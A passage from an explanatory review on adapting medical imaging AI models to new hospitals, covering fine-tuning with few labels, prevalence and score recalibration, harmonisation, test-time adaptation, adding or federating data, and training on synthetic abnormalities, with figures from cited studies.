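Preparing the images correctly mattered far more than fine-tuning. The probe produces tall images, but the network is built for wide ones. The average error was 49 mm when the team squashed the images to fit and about 16 mm when they kept the proportions. A clinic that fine-tuned on squashed images would be using its labels to correct a mistake in its own software. Nomiya and colleagues had a similar problem at Hirosaki, where Sendai's rule for discarding glare and dark areas also removed lesions that doctors could see clearly. A looser rule kept 26% more lesion patches.

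### Where fine-tuning helps most

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *MedAdaptAgent* that very small training sets can do harm. They took networks that outline organs or tumours and fine-tuned part of each on new data, using the same recipe in all ten transfers.

| Labelled target images | Average Dice score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.483 | – |
| 1 | 0.457 | 7 of 10 |
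| 5 | 0.737 | 1 of 10 |
| 20 | 0.697 | 1 of 10 |

Fine-tuning on a single image raised one network's score on retinal photographs from 0 to 0.560, but lowered a heart network's score from 0.842 to 0.468. The average score was lower with 20 images than with five, possibly because the training procedure set aside some of the 20 to decide when to stop. On three transfers, the fine-tuned network scored the same as the original.

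Gu and colleagues mainly study a system in which a language model chooses how to adapt each network and keeps the original if there is no good evidence of improvement. With 20 images, its average score was 0.774 and it made no transfer worse. Nearly all of the gain came from networks that had been failing. The five that started below 0.5 gained an average of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for the five that started above 0.7. This may also help explain the flat ultrasound curve, because that network already followed the outline of the head fairly well. Each of these experiments was run only once, so small differences between the averages mean little.

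### Fifty minutes of walking

Some people with Parkinson's disease have episodes in which their feet suddenly will not move forward, which doctors call freezing of gait. Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*, trained a network to detect these episodes from motion sensors, mostly worn on the legs and feet. They trained it on data from 85 people at KU Leuven in Belgium and tested it on 256 people in six outside groups.

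The team measured how closely the model agreed with experts who had watched videos of the same walks. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of measurements are identical. For the percentage of time a person spent frozen, agreement was 0.886 at Leuven and averaged 0.562 in the outside groups. Fine-tuning on 50 minutes of recordings from each group raised that average to 0.732. The table also includes networks the team trained from scratch on the same 50 minutes.

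| Group | People | Original network | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 7 | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.932 |
| Xuanwu | 12 | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.522 |
| Twente | 21 | 0.610 | 0.838 | 0.961 |
| Radboud | 25 | 0.481 | 0.761 | 0.444 |
| Federal University of ABC | 35 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.676 |
| Mobilise-D | 156 | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.337 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement on the time spent frozen in all six groups, but training from scratch did better in the Twente, Federal University and Stanford groups. The Leuven network was designed for five sensors, and the Twente and Federal University groups had only one each, so pretraining may have helped less there. Stanford had only seven people, too few for a reliable comparison. For the number of episodes, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in every group except Stanford.

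Yang and colleagues chose 50 minutes because the average score gained no more than one percentage point with further data. When a group ran out of recordings, the team carried its last score forward, which may make the curve look flatter than it is. Stanford's score was fixed after 60 minutes, and after 150 minutes only the scores for Radboud and Twente could still change.

The figure of 50 minutes is only the length of the recordings, so it also leaves the number of patients and the amount of work unclear. It could mean ten minutes from each of five people or one minute from each of 50, and the second set would cover far more ways of walking. Experts may need much longer than 50 minutes to label the recordings frame by frame.

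### When a task needs thousands of cases

For some tasks, fine-tuning needs only a few scans. In *Data-centric strategies enable cross-center generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a network that separates the brain from the rest of the head on CT scans. Fine-tuning on five scans significantly improved its performance and 15 improved it further, but 75 were no better than 15. This task is well suited to a small dataset because every scan contains a brain and an annotator's outline labels every point in the image.

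Self-harm is a rare event that takes up one line of a record. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a program that detects it in the notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The program's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.84 at the Melbourne hospital where the team had developed it and 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 km outside the city.

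Retraining the program only on the regional hospital's notes raised this to 0.85, but the team needed all six years of notes, from 2012 to 2017, to reach that score. Only 1.7% of the notes described self-harm, so roughly 190,000 notes would have contained about 3,200 cases. Rozova and colleagues estimate that labelling six years of notes took 6,320 person-hours. At their stated rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, that figure fits all ten years of data they collected, and six years would take about 3,800 hours, which is still about two years' work for one person.

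Adding the regional notes to the Melbourne notes worked less well, with a score of 0.81 when tested on a mixture of the two. In the breathing-tube study, by contrast, data from more hospitals helped. A distance in millimetres means the same thing at every hospital, but the two Australian hospitals' notes used different wording, and self-harm at the regional one more often involved taking medication.

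The amount of local data needed also depends on the type of model. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) tests models that predict deaths in intensive care, using 250 to 16,000 local samples. Logistic regression, a simple method with one weight per variable, stopped improving early. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, needed more data to perform stably. Adding 55,832 samples from another hospital substantially improved all the models when local data were scarce.

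### Local labels set a limit

Fine-tuning teaches a network to reproduce the local labels, including their errors. In the ultrasound study, the hand tracings differed from the hospital's measurements by 10.4 mm on average, so a network that copied the tracings perfectly would still have that much error. Fine-tuning could remove only about 6.6 mm of the original 17.06 mm error, and the best version removed about a fifth of that 6.6 mm.

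A single non-expert made the tracings and could see the hospital's measurement while drawing, so the true disagreement may be larger. The team excluded 10 of the 28 annotated images from testing because their hospital records evidently did not match them. The network's measurements were consistently about 8 mm lower than those the sonographer had made on the same handheld images. Adding a constant to the network's output, without retraining, cut that disagreement to 3.5 mm but worsened agreement with the hospital records.

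In the gait study, the Stanford experts appeared to count long periods of shuffling as freezing, which the Leuven experts had not done. Fine-tuning taught the network to flag shuffling too, and false alarms in Stanford's walks without freezing rose from 0.13 to 0.40 per walk. Whether the network improved depends on which definition is right.

Yang and colleagues also asked another expert to label 29 of the Mobilise-D walks, where freezing episodes typically lasted less than a second. This expert's agreement with the original labels was 0.757 for the time spent frozen, compared with 0.540 for the fine-tuned network. For the number of episodes, the expert scored 0.543 and the network 0.756. The network may have learned the original labellers' habits, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising freezing. Before fine-tuning, a hospital can estimate how much disagreement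 between labellers limits the evaluation by having two people label the same cases independently.

### Testing the tuned model

A hospital with few cases to train on usually has few to test on, so its test results are imprecise. *A deep learning model based on ultrasound imaging* (2026) describes a network that distinguishes cancerous from benign fluid around the lung. After its developers fine-tuned it on 60 images from outside hospitals, its AUROC on other outside images was 0.753. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.596 to 0.885, so the network might be anywhere from slightly better than guessing to quite good.

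The uncertainty is greater for a rare class. If a network finds seven of eight cancers, its measured sensitivity is 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to almost 100%. Finding 88 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 80–94%. Counting patches instead of lesions can hide this problem. Hirosaki's deeply invasive class had 6,234 patches, but they came from only eight lesions, and a network that misclassifies one patch from a lesion is more likely to misclassify the others.

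Small test sets are even less reliable when a hospital uses them to choose between several versions of a model. If a hospital has labelled six ill and six healthy patients, the AUROC depends on only 36 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Among many versions, one is likely to rank those pairs well by luck. Gu and colleagues tested this in 13 classification transfers, each with four random draws of 12 or 18 labelled images. Choosing the version with the highest AUROC on those images gave a worse model than the original in 13 of 52 cases. In the worst case, the AUROC on new images fell by 0.343. When the team required evidence of improvement over the original model, 9 of the 52 choices were still worse than the original, and the largest loss was 0.184.

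All images from one patient also have to go into the same set, either training or test. Yang and colleagues split their data by person. At Hirosaki, Nomiya and colleagues kept images of each lesion together but not images of each patient, so two lesions from the same bowel could end up in different sets. In Gu and colleagues' outlining experiments, slices from one patient's scan could be in both sets, which may have inflated the gains. Splitting by patient number can still miss overlaps, since Gao and colleagues found one fetus recorded under two numbers.

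A hospital should also compare the old and new models class by class, and report the number of patients in each class. At Hirosaki, accuracy, average sensitivity and the average F1 score all rose even though the local networks missed more of the most serious cancers.

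## What can be done besides fine-tuning on local labels?

A hospital that cannot label enough cases for fine-tuning can still correct an imported model. The simplest correction needs only an estimate of how common the disease is. Others need a few labelled cases, a batch of unlabelled images, or data from other hospitals.

### Correcting for prevalence

If two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the target hospital can correct each prediction by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the two hospitals' disease odds:

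corrected odds = predicted odds × (disease odds at target ÷ disease odds at source)

In the earlier example, where 10% of patients are ill at the source hospital and 1% at the target, the ratio is (1/99) ÷ (1/9) = 1/11, so a prediction of 50% becomes about 8%, one of 90% becomes 45%, and one of 99% becomes 90%. Doctors who want to act at a risk of 10% can keep that threshold for the corrected predictions. Raising the threshold on the uncorrected predictions to 55% would flag the same patients.

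Like other forms of recalibration, this leaves the patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the ranking.

The formula also assumes that the model was calibrated at the source hospital, which neural networks often aren't. Godau and colleagues therefore combine recalibration with the prevalence correction. They refit the model's scores on labelled cases from the source, weighting each class by its prevalence at the target divided by its prevalence at the source. In the example, ill patients get a weight of 0.1 and healthy ones 1.1. The refitting learns a divisor for the log-odds and a constant to add for each class. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, learns only the divisor. It leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged because the log-odds are 0, but the right answer in the example is 8%.

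Godau and colleagues tested this correction on 30 image tasks. It kept calibration error close to zero even when one class was ten times as common as the other, cut the average cost of wrong decisions by 25%, and still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly off. However, they created the shifts by leaving images out of the test sets, so the images of each class looked the same before and after. The correction would be less accurate at a hospital with a different scanner or patients at an earlier stage of disease.

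### A few local labels

With some labelled cases, a hospital can check the model's calibration directly and fit the divisor and constant to its own patients. This is useful even after the model has been in use for years. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for sudden kidney damage, in which the ranking of patients held steady while calibration got worse.

The hospital can also choose a new threshold, such as the score that catches 90% of its ill patients. But this threshold depends only on the ill patients with the lowest scores, so if the hospital has ten ill patients, one unusual case can move it a long way.

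A threshold for dismissing patients needs even more cases, because the hospital has to show that almost nobody it dismisses is ill. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) studies how many mammograms a model could safely remove from radiologists' reading lists. It calculates a 99% confidence upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed women. If a hospital finds no cancer among 300 dismissed women, that limit is still 1.5%, which is not very reassuring when only 2.5% of all the women screened have cancer. With no cancers among 1,000 dismissed women, it falls to about 0.5%. A model trained on American and Australian mammograms could dismiss 13% of examinations in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador if the target was to keep 98% of cancers for review, and 20% if the target was 95%.

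### Making the images look alike

Harmonisation changes the target hospital's images, or their features, to resemble the source hospital's, and it needs no labels. The simplest version rescales each image's pixel values to a standard range. For tissue slides, a common method estimates the colours of the slide's two dyes, calculates how much of each dye every pixel contains, and redraws the slide using the dye colours of a reference slide.

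*MorphGen* (2025) compares this kind of stain normalisation with plain training and with augmentation, in which developers randomly alter the training images so that the network cannot rely on their exact appearance. The table gives scores out of 100 on Camelyon17, the lymph node collection, for networks trained on images from a single hospital.

| Training hospital | Plain training | Stain normalisation | Augmentation |
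|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 93.1 |
| 1 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 78.9 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 73.3 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 65.8 | 74.8 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 85.9 | 91.3 |

Stain normalisation helped in four of five cases, by 32 points in one of them. Augmentation worked better in all five and needs nothing from the target hospital. But only the developer can apply augmentation, so a hospital that has already bought a model can use only normalisation of the two.

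Harmonisation also helps networks that outline organs or tumours. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on seven types of image, each with a network trained on one collection and tested on another. The five methods that alter the image were the most stable group. On average they recovered between 19% and 46% of the Dice score lost on the new collection, depending on the type of image. The most successful method separates an image's coarse patterns, such as overall brightness, from fine ones such as edges, and replaces only the coarse ones with those of a source-style image. It raised the Dice score by 0.118 on average. On thyroid ultrasound it raised the score by about 0.35, which would put the network well above its score on the source collection, so those target images were probably easier to outline than the source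 images.

Matching brightness or colour can also erase real differences between patients. If the target hospital's patients have more fluid in their lungs, their X-rays should be whiter, and forcing the average brightness to match would remove some of the evidence of that fluid.

One way around this is to scan the same tissue on both machines, so that any difference must come from the scanner. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses control regions from the same slide to correct a network's features. This reduced the distance between the features of identical tissue on different scanners by 16–38%, although in some settings a simpler correction did about as well. These measurements did not cover diagnoses, which do not necessarily improve when features are closer.

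### Matching the scores

A hospital can also leave the images alone and correct the model's scores. Roschewitz and colleagues did this for the mammography model whose threshold failed on Giotto images. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores for a reference set from the old scanner and for a set of unlabelled cases from the new one.
2. Match the two sets by rank, so that the score at the top 5% of the new set maps to the score at the top 5% of the old set, and so on for every percentage.
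3. Apply this mapping to each new patient's score, and keep the old threshold.

This mapping halved the calibration error on the Giotto images, from 0.29 to 0.14, almost the same as on the old scanner (0.13). On Siemens and GE scanners it restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, but their sum hardly changed, so it exchanged one kind of error for the other. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough, and results were near their best with 500, which many screening sites collect within days. In simulations, refitting the mapping every week on the previous two weeks' cases also handled a gradual change of scanner and a software update that sharpened the images. Each scanner had its own mapping, so a change to one scanner did not affect the others.

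Like the prevalence correction, the mapping cannot improve the ranking. It also assumes that the disease is about equally common in both sets of cases. If it isn't, the method treats a real difference between patients as an effect of the scanner.

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a source hospital where 10% of patients are ill, so it flags 18% of them. A target hospital has a new scanner, and only 1% of its patients are ill. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model should flag 10.8% of patients. Matching makes the score distributions at the two hospitals the same, so the model flags 18% instead. The table shows the results in both directions, assuming that the scores of ill and healthy patients each follow a bell curve and that the new scanner has not changed how the scores rank patients.

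| Ill at source | Ill at target | Share flagged after matching | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 95% | 83% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.8% | 77% | 97% |

The last row shows the most dangerous case. The target hospital has ten times as many ill patients, but matching keeps the number of flags at the source hospital's normal level, so the model misses 23% of ill patients instead of 10%.

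If the hospital knows its prevalence, it can avoid this by resampling the reference set to that prevalence before matching. It can also estimate prevalence from unlabelled images, but this is harder when the scanner has changed too. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so someone can investigate.

### Adapting the network to unlabelled images

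Test-time adaptation changes the network itself during use, without labels. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its spread, using values recorded during training. The mildest form replaces these values with ones calculated from the target hospital's images. Like score matching, this can wrongly correct for a different mix of patients as if the difference came from the scanner.

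A more ambitious form, entropy minimisation, trains the network to be more confident. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.06 for 99%. For each batch of images, the method calculates the average entropy and adjusts the scale and offset in the normalisation layers to reduce it. If a new scanner has brought ill and healthy patients closer together in the network's outputs but left most on the correct side of the decision boundary, this pushes the two groups apart again.

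But a network can also become more confident by giving every patient the same diagnosis. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) shows both outcomes for a network trained at one Camelyon17 hospital and adapted to two others.

| Target hospital | Images with tumour | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
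| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At Hospital 5, the shift had already moved most tumour images to the normal side of the decision boundary. Entropy minimisation grouped them with the normal images and moved the remaining tumour images to that side too. The network became confident but missed every tumour. The same failure would be hard to notice in a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, because calling everyone healthy is right 99% of the time.

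Nielen and colleagues prevent the collapse by giving each predicted class the same total weight in the loss. This suits a collection where half the images show tumour. But if a network flags 1% of images, those images get half the total weight, and many of them may be false alarms.

Methods that train the network on its own most confident predictions have a similar weakness. In *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*, Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026) applied a network trained on bowel tissue to lymph nodes, where it overpredicted cancer. Standard methods of this kind made the overprediction worse. Their method, which makes the network less confident in its least certain predictions of the overpredicted class, did better.

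The average benefit of test-time adaptation for classification is close to zero across many methods. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on five networks and two tissue collections, in 2,958 runs that included unadapted networks for comparison. No method raised the average AUROC by more than 0.001. Thirteen changed it by 0.002 or less, and the other three lowered it by 0.016, 0.039 and 0.134. In 54 runs, the AUROC stayed about the same while calibration became clearly worse, which a hospital tracking only the AUROC would have missed. The methods ran with their default settings and changed only a small part of the three larger networks, so careful tuning might do better, but it would require the labels these methods are supposed to avoid needing.

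Results for outlining are better. In the benchmark by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, all four groups of methods improved the average Dice score, but every group included some methods that did worse than no adaptation on particular tasks. A hospital without labels cannot reliably tell in advance whether a method will help or hurt on its own task.

### More cancers, worse detection

When a hospital has few cases of a disease, developers often add cases from elsewhere. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, using data from the Newfoundland and Labrador screening programme, where 149 of 5,997 examinations were positive. They added abnormal cases from two public collections, CMMD (digital mammograms from China) and CBIS-DDSM (scanned films). Neither collection has normal screening examinations,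 so all the negative cases came from the provincial programme.

The team froze a network pretrained on mammograms and trained only a final layer. They tested every version on the same held-out Newfoundland images, using a threshold chosen for the version trained only on local data.

| Training data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| With abnormal cases from CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
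| With abnormal cases from CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| With abnormal cases from both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

All three drops were statistically significant, but the test treated several views from the same examination as independent, which overstates the evidence. The further drop with both collections is small compared with the uncertainty in each score.

To find out why, the team trained a last layer on the same frozen features to identify which collection each image came from. It was right for 98.8–100% of the images in each collection, with an AUROC of 0.9998. Before training, the team had cropped every image to the breast, blacked out the background and rescaled the pixel values identically, so this simple harmonisation had not hidden the source. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the network learned to detect the source instead of the disease. Every outside image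 was abnormal, so the network could label those images correctly by recognising their source.

Another of their results does not fit that explanation well. When they tested the networks on Newfoundland images mixed with abnormal images from the outside collections, the AUROCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. A network that had learned to call every outside image abnormal should have done extremely well on this test.

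Dilution of the local positives may explain the fall better. Each training batch had exactly 20 positive images, all of them local when the team trained on Newfoundland alone. CMMD has 3,712 images and Newfoundland has only a few hundred positive ones, so if the team added most of CMMD, only two or three of the 20 would have been local. The network would then have learned mainly from obvious, biopsied lesions and very little from the subtle ones that screening has to find. The experiment shows that adding the outside cases did harm, but it cannot separate dilution from a shortcut. Keeping the number of local positives in each batch fixed would help separate the two.

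### The data addition dilemma

Adding data has two effects that pull in opposite directions. A larger training set leaves less to chance, but cases from other hospitals make the training data less like the target hospital's patients. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe this with a simplified formula for the distance between the training data and the target:

distance = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

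Here n₁ of the n training cases come from a first source at distance d₁ from the target, and the rest come from a second source at distance d₂. If the first source is the target hospital itself, d₁ is about 0. Adding data from three other hospitals of the same size quadruples the number of cases but raises the distance to 0.75 × d₂. This is worthwhile if d₂ is small or the target hospital has very few cases of its own.

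Shen and colleagues tested the effect of adding another hospital's records to the training data, using models that predict death in intensive care and records from 12 American hospitals. They trained on 1,500 stays from each hospital and tested on 400. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUROC at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01.

To predict which hospitals would help, they trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. Models tended to lose more accuracy between hospitals that the classifier could separate more easily, but the correlation was weak (−0.30). Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not predict the loss significantly. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper prints "worst three"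 for both results, but the first must be the best three.) Adding a random mixture of data from all the hospitals did not change the AUROC. At most of the hospitals, only 5–10% of patients died, so each test set contained about 20 to 40 deaths, and differences this small could be due to chance.

A model's average performance can also improve while its performance for some patients gets worse. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients rose from 58% to 83% at one hospital but fell from 75% to 50% at another, probably because the groups were small. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even when the test patients came from the hospital whose data had been added. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026),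 which also uses intensive care records, found that adding more samples from a group did not reliably produce larger gains for that group.

### Training together without sharing images

In federated training, the model travels and the data stay. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, describe the standard method, federated averaging:

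1. A central server sends the current weights to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the network on its own cases for a few passes and returns the new weights.
3. The server averages the returned weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of cases, and starts the next round.

If a hospital with 900 images returns a value of 0.4 for some weight and a hospital with 100 images returns 0.8, the new value is the average weighted by image count, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. The smaller hospital therefore has little influence and may still need to fine-tune the result. The returned weights can also reveal information about individual patients. Hospitals can limit this by capping each case's effect on training and adding random noise, but this usually reduces accuracy.

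Sinhal and colleagues cite an experiment by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues on more than 610,000 chest X-rays from five collections on three continents, in which federated training gave better results at outside hospitals than training at a single site. This experiment and the mammography study seem to contradict each other because they added different kinds of data. Chest X-ray collections usually include both normal and abnormal images, so an image's source predicts its label much less reliably than in the mammography study. Variety also helps most when the model has to work at hospitals outside the training set, whereas the mammography team wanted a model for one programme. More sites also helped in the 23-hospital breathing-tube study, where the labels were comparable between hospitals.

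Federated training solves the problem of access to data, but the averaged network still learns from every hospital's labels and habits.

Hospitals can also train their models separately and combine them later. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) merges one model from each hospital at test time, using a batch of 16 to 64 unlabelled target images to choose the mixture. This avoids mixing unlike data during training. But the choice relies on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and a confident model can be wrong, as happened at Hospital 5.

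### Methods built for unseen hospitals

A developer who sells to many hospitals would prefer a model that works at a new one without any correction. Domain generalisation methods aim for this by training on several hospitals and favouring features that work at all of them. One approach adds a second network that predicts the hospital from the features, and trains the main network to produce features that make this prediction impossible. This can backfire when the disease is much more common at one hospital. Signs of pneumonia, for example, then help to identify the hospital, so removing information about the hospital also removes some of the information needed to detect pneumonia.

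These methods have a poor record against ordinary pooled training, which minimises the average error over all the hospitals' cases. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study from outside medicine, starts from the finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that carefully tuned pooled training matches or beats the prominent specialised methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several later studies with similar results, including one in which an improved version of pooled training beat all the recent specialised methods on a standard benchmark.

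Studies of medical images have found similar results. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared 28 methods on a collection of tissue images, leaving out each source of images in turn for testing. Ordinary pooled training improved considerably when the researchers randomly varied the stain colours during training, though they caution that their ranking of the methods holds only for that collection. *MorphGen* reports that ordinary training with augmentation averaged 85.5 on Camelyon17, while two specialised methods for training at a single hospital averaged 77.8 and 62.3.

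Features that work at every hospital cannot resolve differences in labelling. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* therefore recommends giving the model information about where a case comes from, rather than hiding it, so that the model can adjust its prediction. The risk is that the model will use the hospital as a shortcut.

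## How are synthetic abnormalities made, and what does a network learn from them?

Hospitals have many healthy scans but few labelled scans of any one disease. When Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) published *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation*, only about 200 CT scans with outlined liver tumours were publicly available. A developer can make more labelled scans by adding artificial abnormalities to healthy ones. The program records which pixels it changed and by how much, so the label is exact and nobody has to outline the abnormality by hand.

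Training on synthetic abnormalities could also help a network detect diseases that nobody thought to label. *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to notice a gorilla superimposed on the image. A network trained to detect any departure from normal anatomy might find abnormalities that a radiologist looking for a particular disease would miss.

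### Foreign patch interpolation

The method that Tan and colleagues introduced needs only healthy scans. It makes each training example from two patients, A and B:

1. Choose a square at random, between 10% and 40% as wide as the image.
2. Choose a weight α at random between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each pixel in A's square with (1 − α) × A + α × B, using B's pixel from the same position.
4. Train the network to output α at each pixel in the square and 0 everywhere else.

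If a pixel has the value 100 in A and 180 in B, and α is 0.3, the new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 180 = 124, and the target is 0.3. If A and B have the same value at that position, as in the black background, the pixel doesn't change and the target is 0.

The network receives only the 124. The same value could come from blending 100 with 148 at α = 0.5, or from an untouched pixel, so the network has to judge from the surroundings whether this brightness and texture belong there. If its output is p, the loss for the pixel is

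−α log p − (1 − α) log(1 − p)

For training pixels that look alike, the average loss is lowest when p equals their average α. The output therefore estimates how much foreign tissue is mixed in. On a real patient's scan, this estimate is used as an abnormality score, which assumes that diseased tissue looks foreign too.

The graded target was essential. Tan and colleagues tried replacing the patch completely every time, and separately tried blending by varying amounts while giving every altered pixel a target of 1. Networks trained in either way could not reliably detect other kinds of planted abnormality.

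With the graded target, the network had an AUROC of 0.932 for identifying brain scans with planted distortions, shifts and noise. Three older methods scored about 0.5. Two of them learn to reproduce healthy images and flag whatever they reproduce badly, which works poorly when an abnormality is small and no brighter than its surroundings.

Real disease was much harder to detect. On DeepLesion, a collection of CT scans from 4,427 patients, the AUROC for separating images with lesions from images without was 0.648. The older methods scored between 0.405 and 0.501. For locating the lesions, the pixel-level AUROC was 0.701, compared with 0.923 for the same kind of network trained on real lesions. Some of the DeepLesion images treated as normal may contain unmarked lesions, which would lower every method's score.

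### Finding the seam instead of the disease

A pasted square has straight edges where the brightness jumps, and a network can find it by looking for those edges. This is a shortcut, because a real tumour has no such edges. Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023), in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, found signs of this shortcut in a network trained on box-shaped patches in abdominal CT scans. Its average precision, a summary of the precision–recall curve, was 0.845 on 200 test scans. It fell to 0.740 when they added 60 scans whose synthetic abnormalities had smooth edges, though those scans may also have been harder for other reasons.

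They tried two remedies. One blurs the patch's outline so that α rises gradually from 0 at the edge. The other replaces some of the boxes with spheres and with irregular shapes drawn by a simulated brush that moves at random. The table gives average precision on all 260 scans.

| Shapes in training | Hard edges | Hard and smooth edges | Both networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 0.740 | 0.681 | – |
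| Boxes, spheres and irregular shapes | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.881 |

Varied shapes raised the score, but smoothing the edges lowered it unless the two networks were combined. When Naval Marimont and Tarroni doubled the patches' width and changed how the network scanned each image, smoothing also helped on its own. The scores were 0.874 with hard edges, 0.894 with smooth edges and 0.940 with the two networks combined.

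Poisson blending removes the seam by copying the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixels themselves. For example, a row of five pixels from patient B might have the values 180, 190, 210, 190 and 180, while patient A's image has the value 100 at both ends of the row. Pasting B's middle three pixels gives 100, 190, 210, 190, 100, with a jump of 90 at each edge. Poisson blending keeps the ends at 100 and uses B's steps of +10, +20, −20 and −10, which gives 100, 110, 130, 110, 100 and preserves the bump without the seam. If B's steps don't fit exactly between A's ends, the method chooses the values whose steps are closest to B's in total squared error.

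This can make the abnormality too faint. Müller, Baugh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Aware and Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Localisation*, note that a blended patch may look like normal variation between people. They therefore enlarge the steps before blending. Doubling them in the example would give 100, 120, 160, 120, 100. On a small collection of chest X-rays with lung nodules, this version raised the pixel-level AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90. They also changed the number and position of the patches, so the larger steps may not account for all of the improvement. Results on two large CT collections were weak, and on one of them the AUROC for identifying images with lesions was below 0.5.

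### Several kinds of abnormality

A network trained for too long on one kind of planted abnormality can become a specialist in that kind. Without real cases to test on, developers have often chosen the length of training arbitrarily. Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Many tasks make light work*, created five kinds of abnormality and held some back to decide when to stop:

- a Poisson-blended patch from another scan in the same collection
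- a Poisson-blended patch from an unrelated collection
- tissue pulled towards a point
- tissue pushed away from a point
- a region made smoothly brighter or darker

Most of these have no α, so the target depends on how much a pixel's brightness changed. For a change of c, the target is 1 − exp(−c²/2σ²), where σ sets the scale. A change of σ gives a target of 0.39, and a change of 2σ gives 0.86.

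Baugh and colleagues trained their method on MRI scans of healthy young volunteers and tested it on hospital scans of patients with brain tumours or strokes. Its average precision for individual pixels was 0.762 for tumours and 0.459 for strokes, compared with 0.483 and 0.186 for the best earlier methods. On chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, its average precision for whole images was 0.784. The best earlier method scored 0.748, and the best earlier method trained on planted abnormalities scored 0.658.

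The tumour result on brain scans depended heavily on combining five networks, each trained on a different kind of abnormality. Individually, the networks scored 0.469 on average, slightly below the best earlier method. Training each network on four kinds of abnormality instead of one lowered their combined tumour score to 0.525, though it slightly raised the chest X-ray score.

Methods of this type won the MOOD challenge, a contest in detecting abnormalities in brain MRI and abdominal CT, every year from 2020 to 2022. Tan and colleagues won in 2020, and Naval Marimont and Tarroni in 2022. The organisers keep the test scans secret, so teams cannot tune their methods to them. But the test set mixes real disease with planted abnormalities and image faults, so a high rank does not show how well a method detects disease.

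### Tumours modelled by hand

If developers know which disease they want to find, they can imitate it. Hu and colleagues wrote a program that builds a liver tumour in a healthy CT scan in these steps:

1. An existing network outlines the liver. Anything in it clearly brighter than average counts as a blood vessel, and the program picks a random place where the tumour will not touch one.
2. The program generates random noise that is darker on average than the liver, then enlarges and blurs it until its grain resembles real tissue.
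3. It draws an ellipsoid, deforms it and softens its edge.
4. It blends the noise into the scan inside this shape.
5. To make the tumour look more realistic, it pushes the surrounding tissue outwards and brightens the rim to imitate a capsule.

The synthetic tumours looked convincing. A medical professional with six years' experience mistook 21 of 29 for real. Another with 15 years' experience mistook 7 of 19 for real and was unsure about 11 others.

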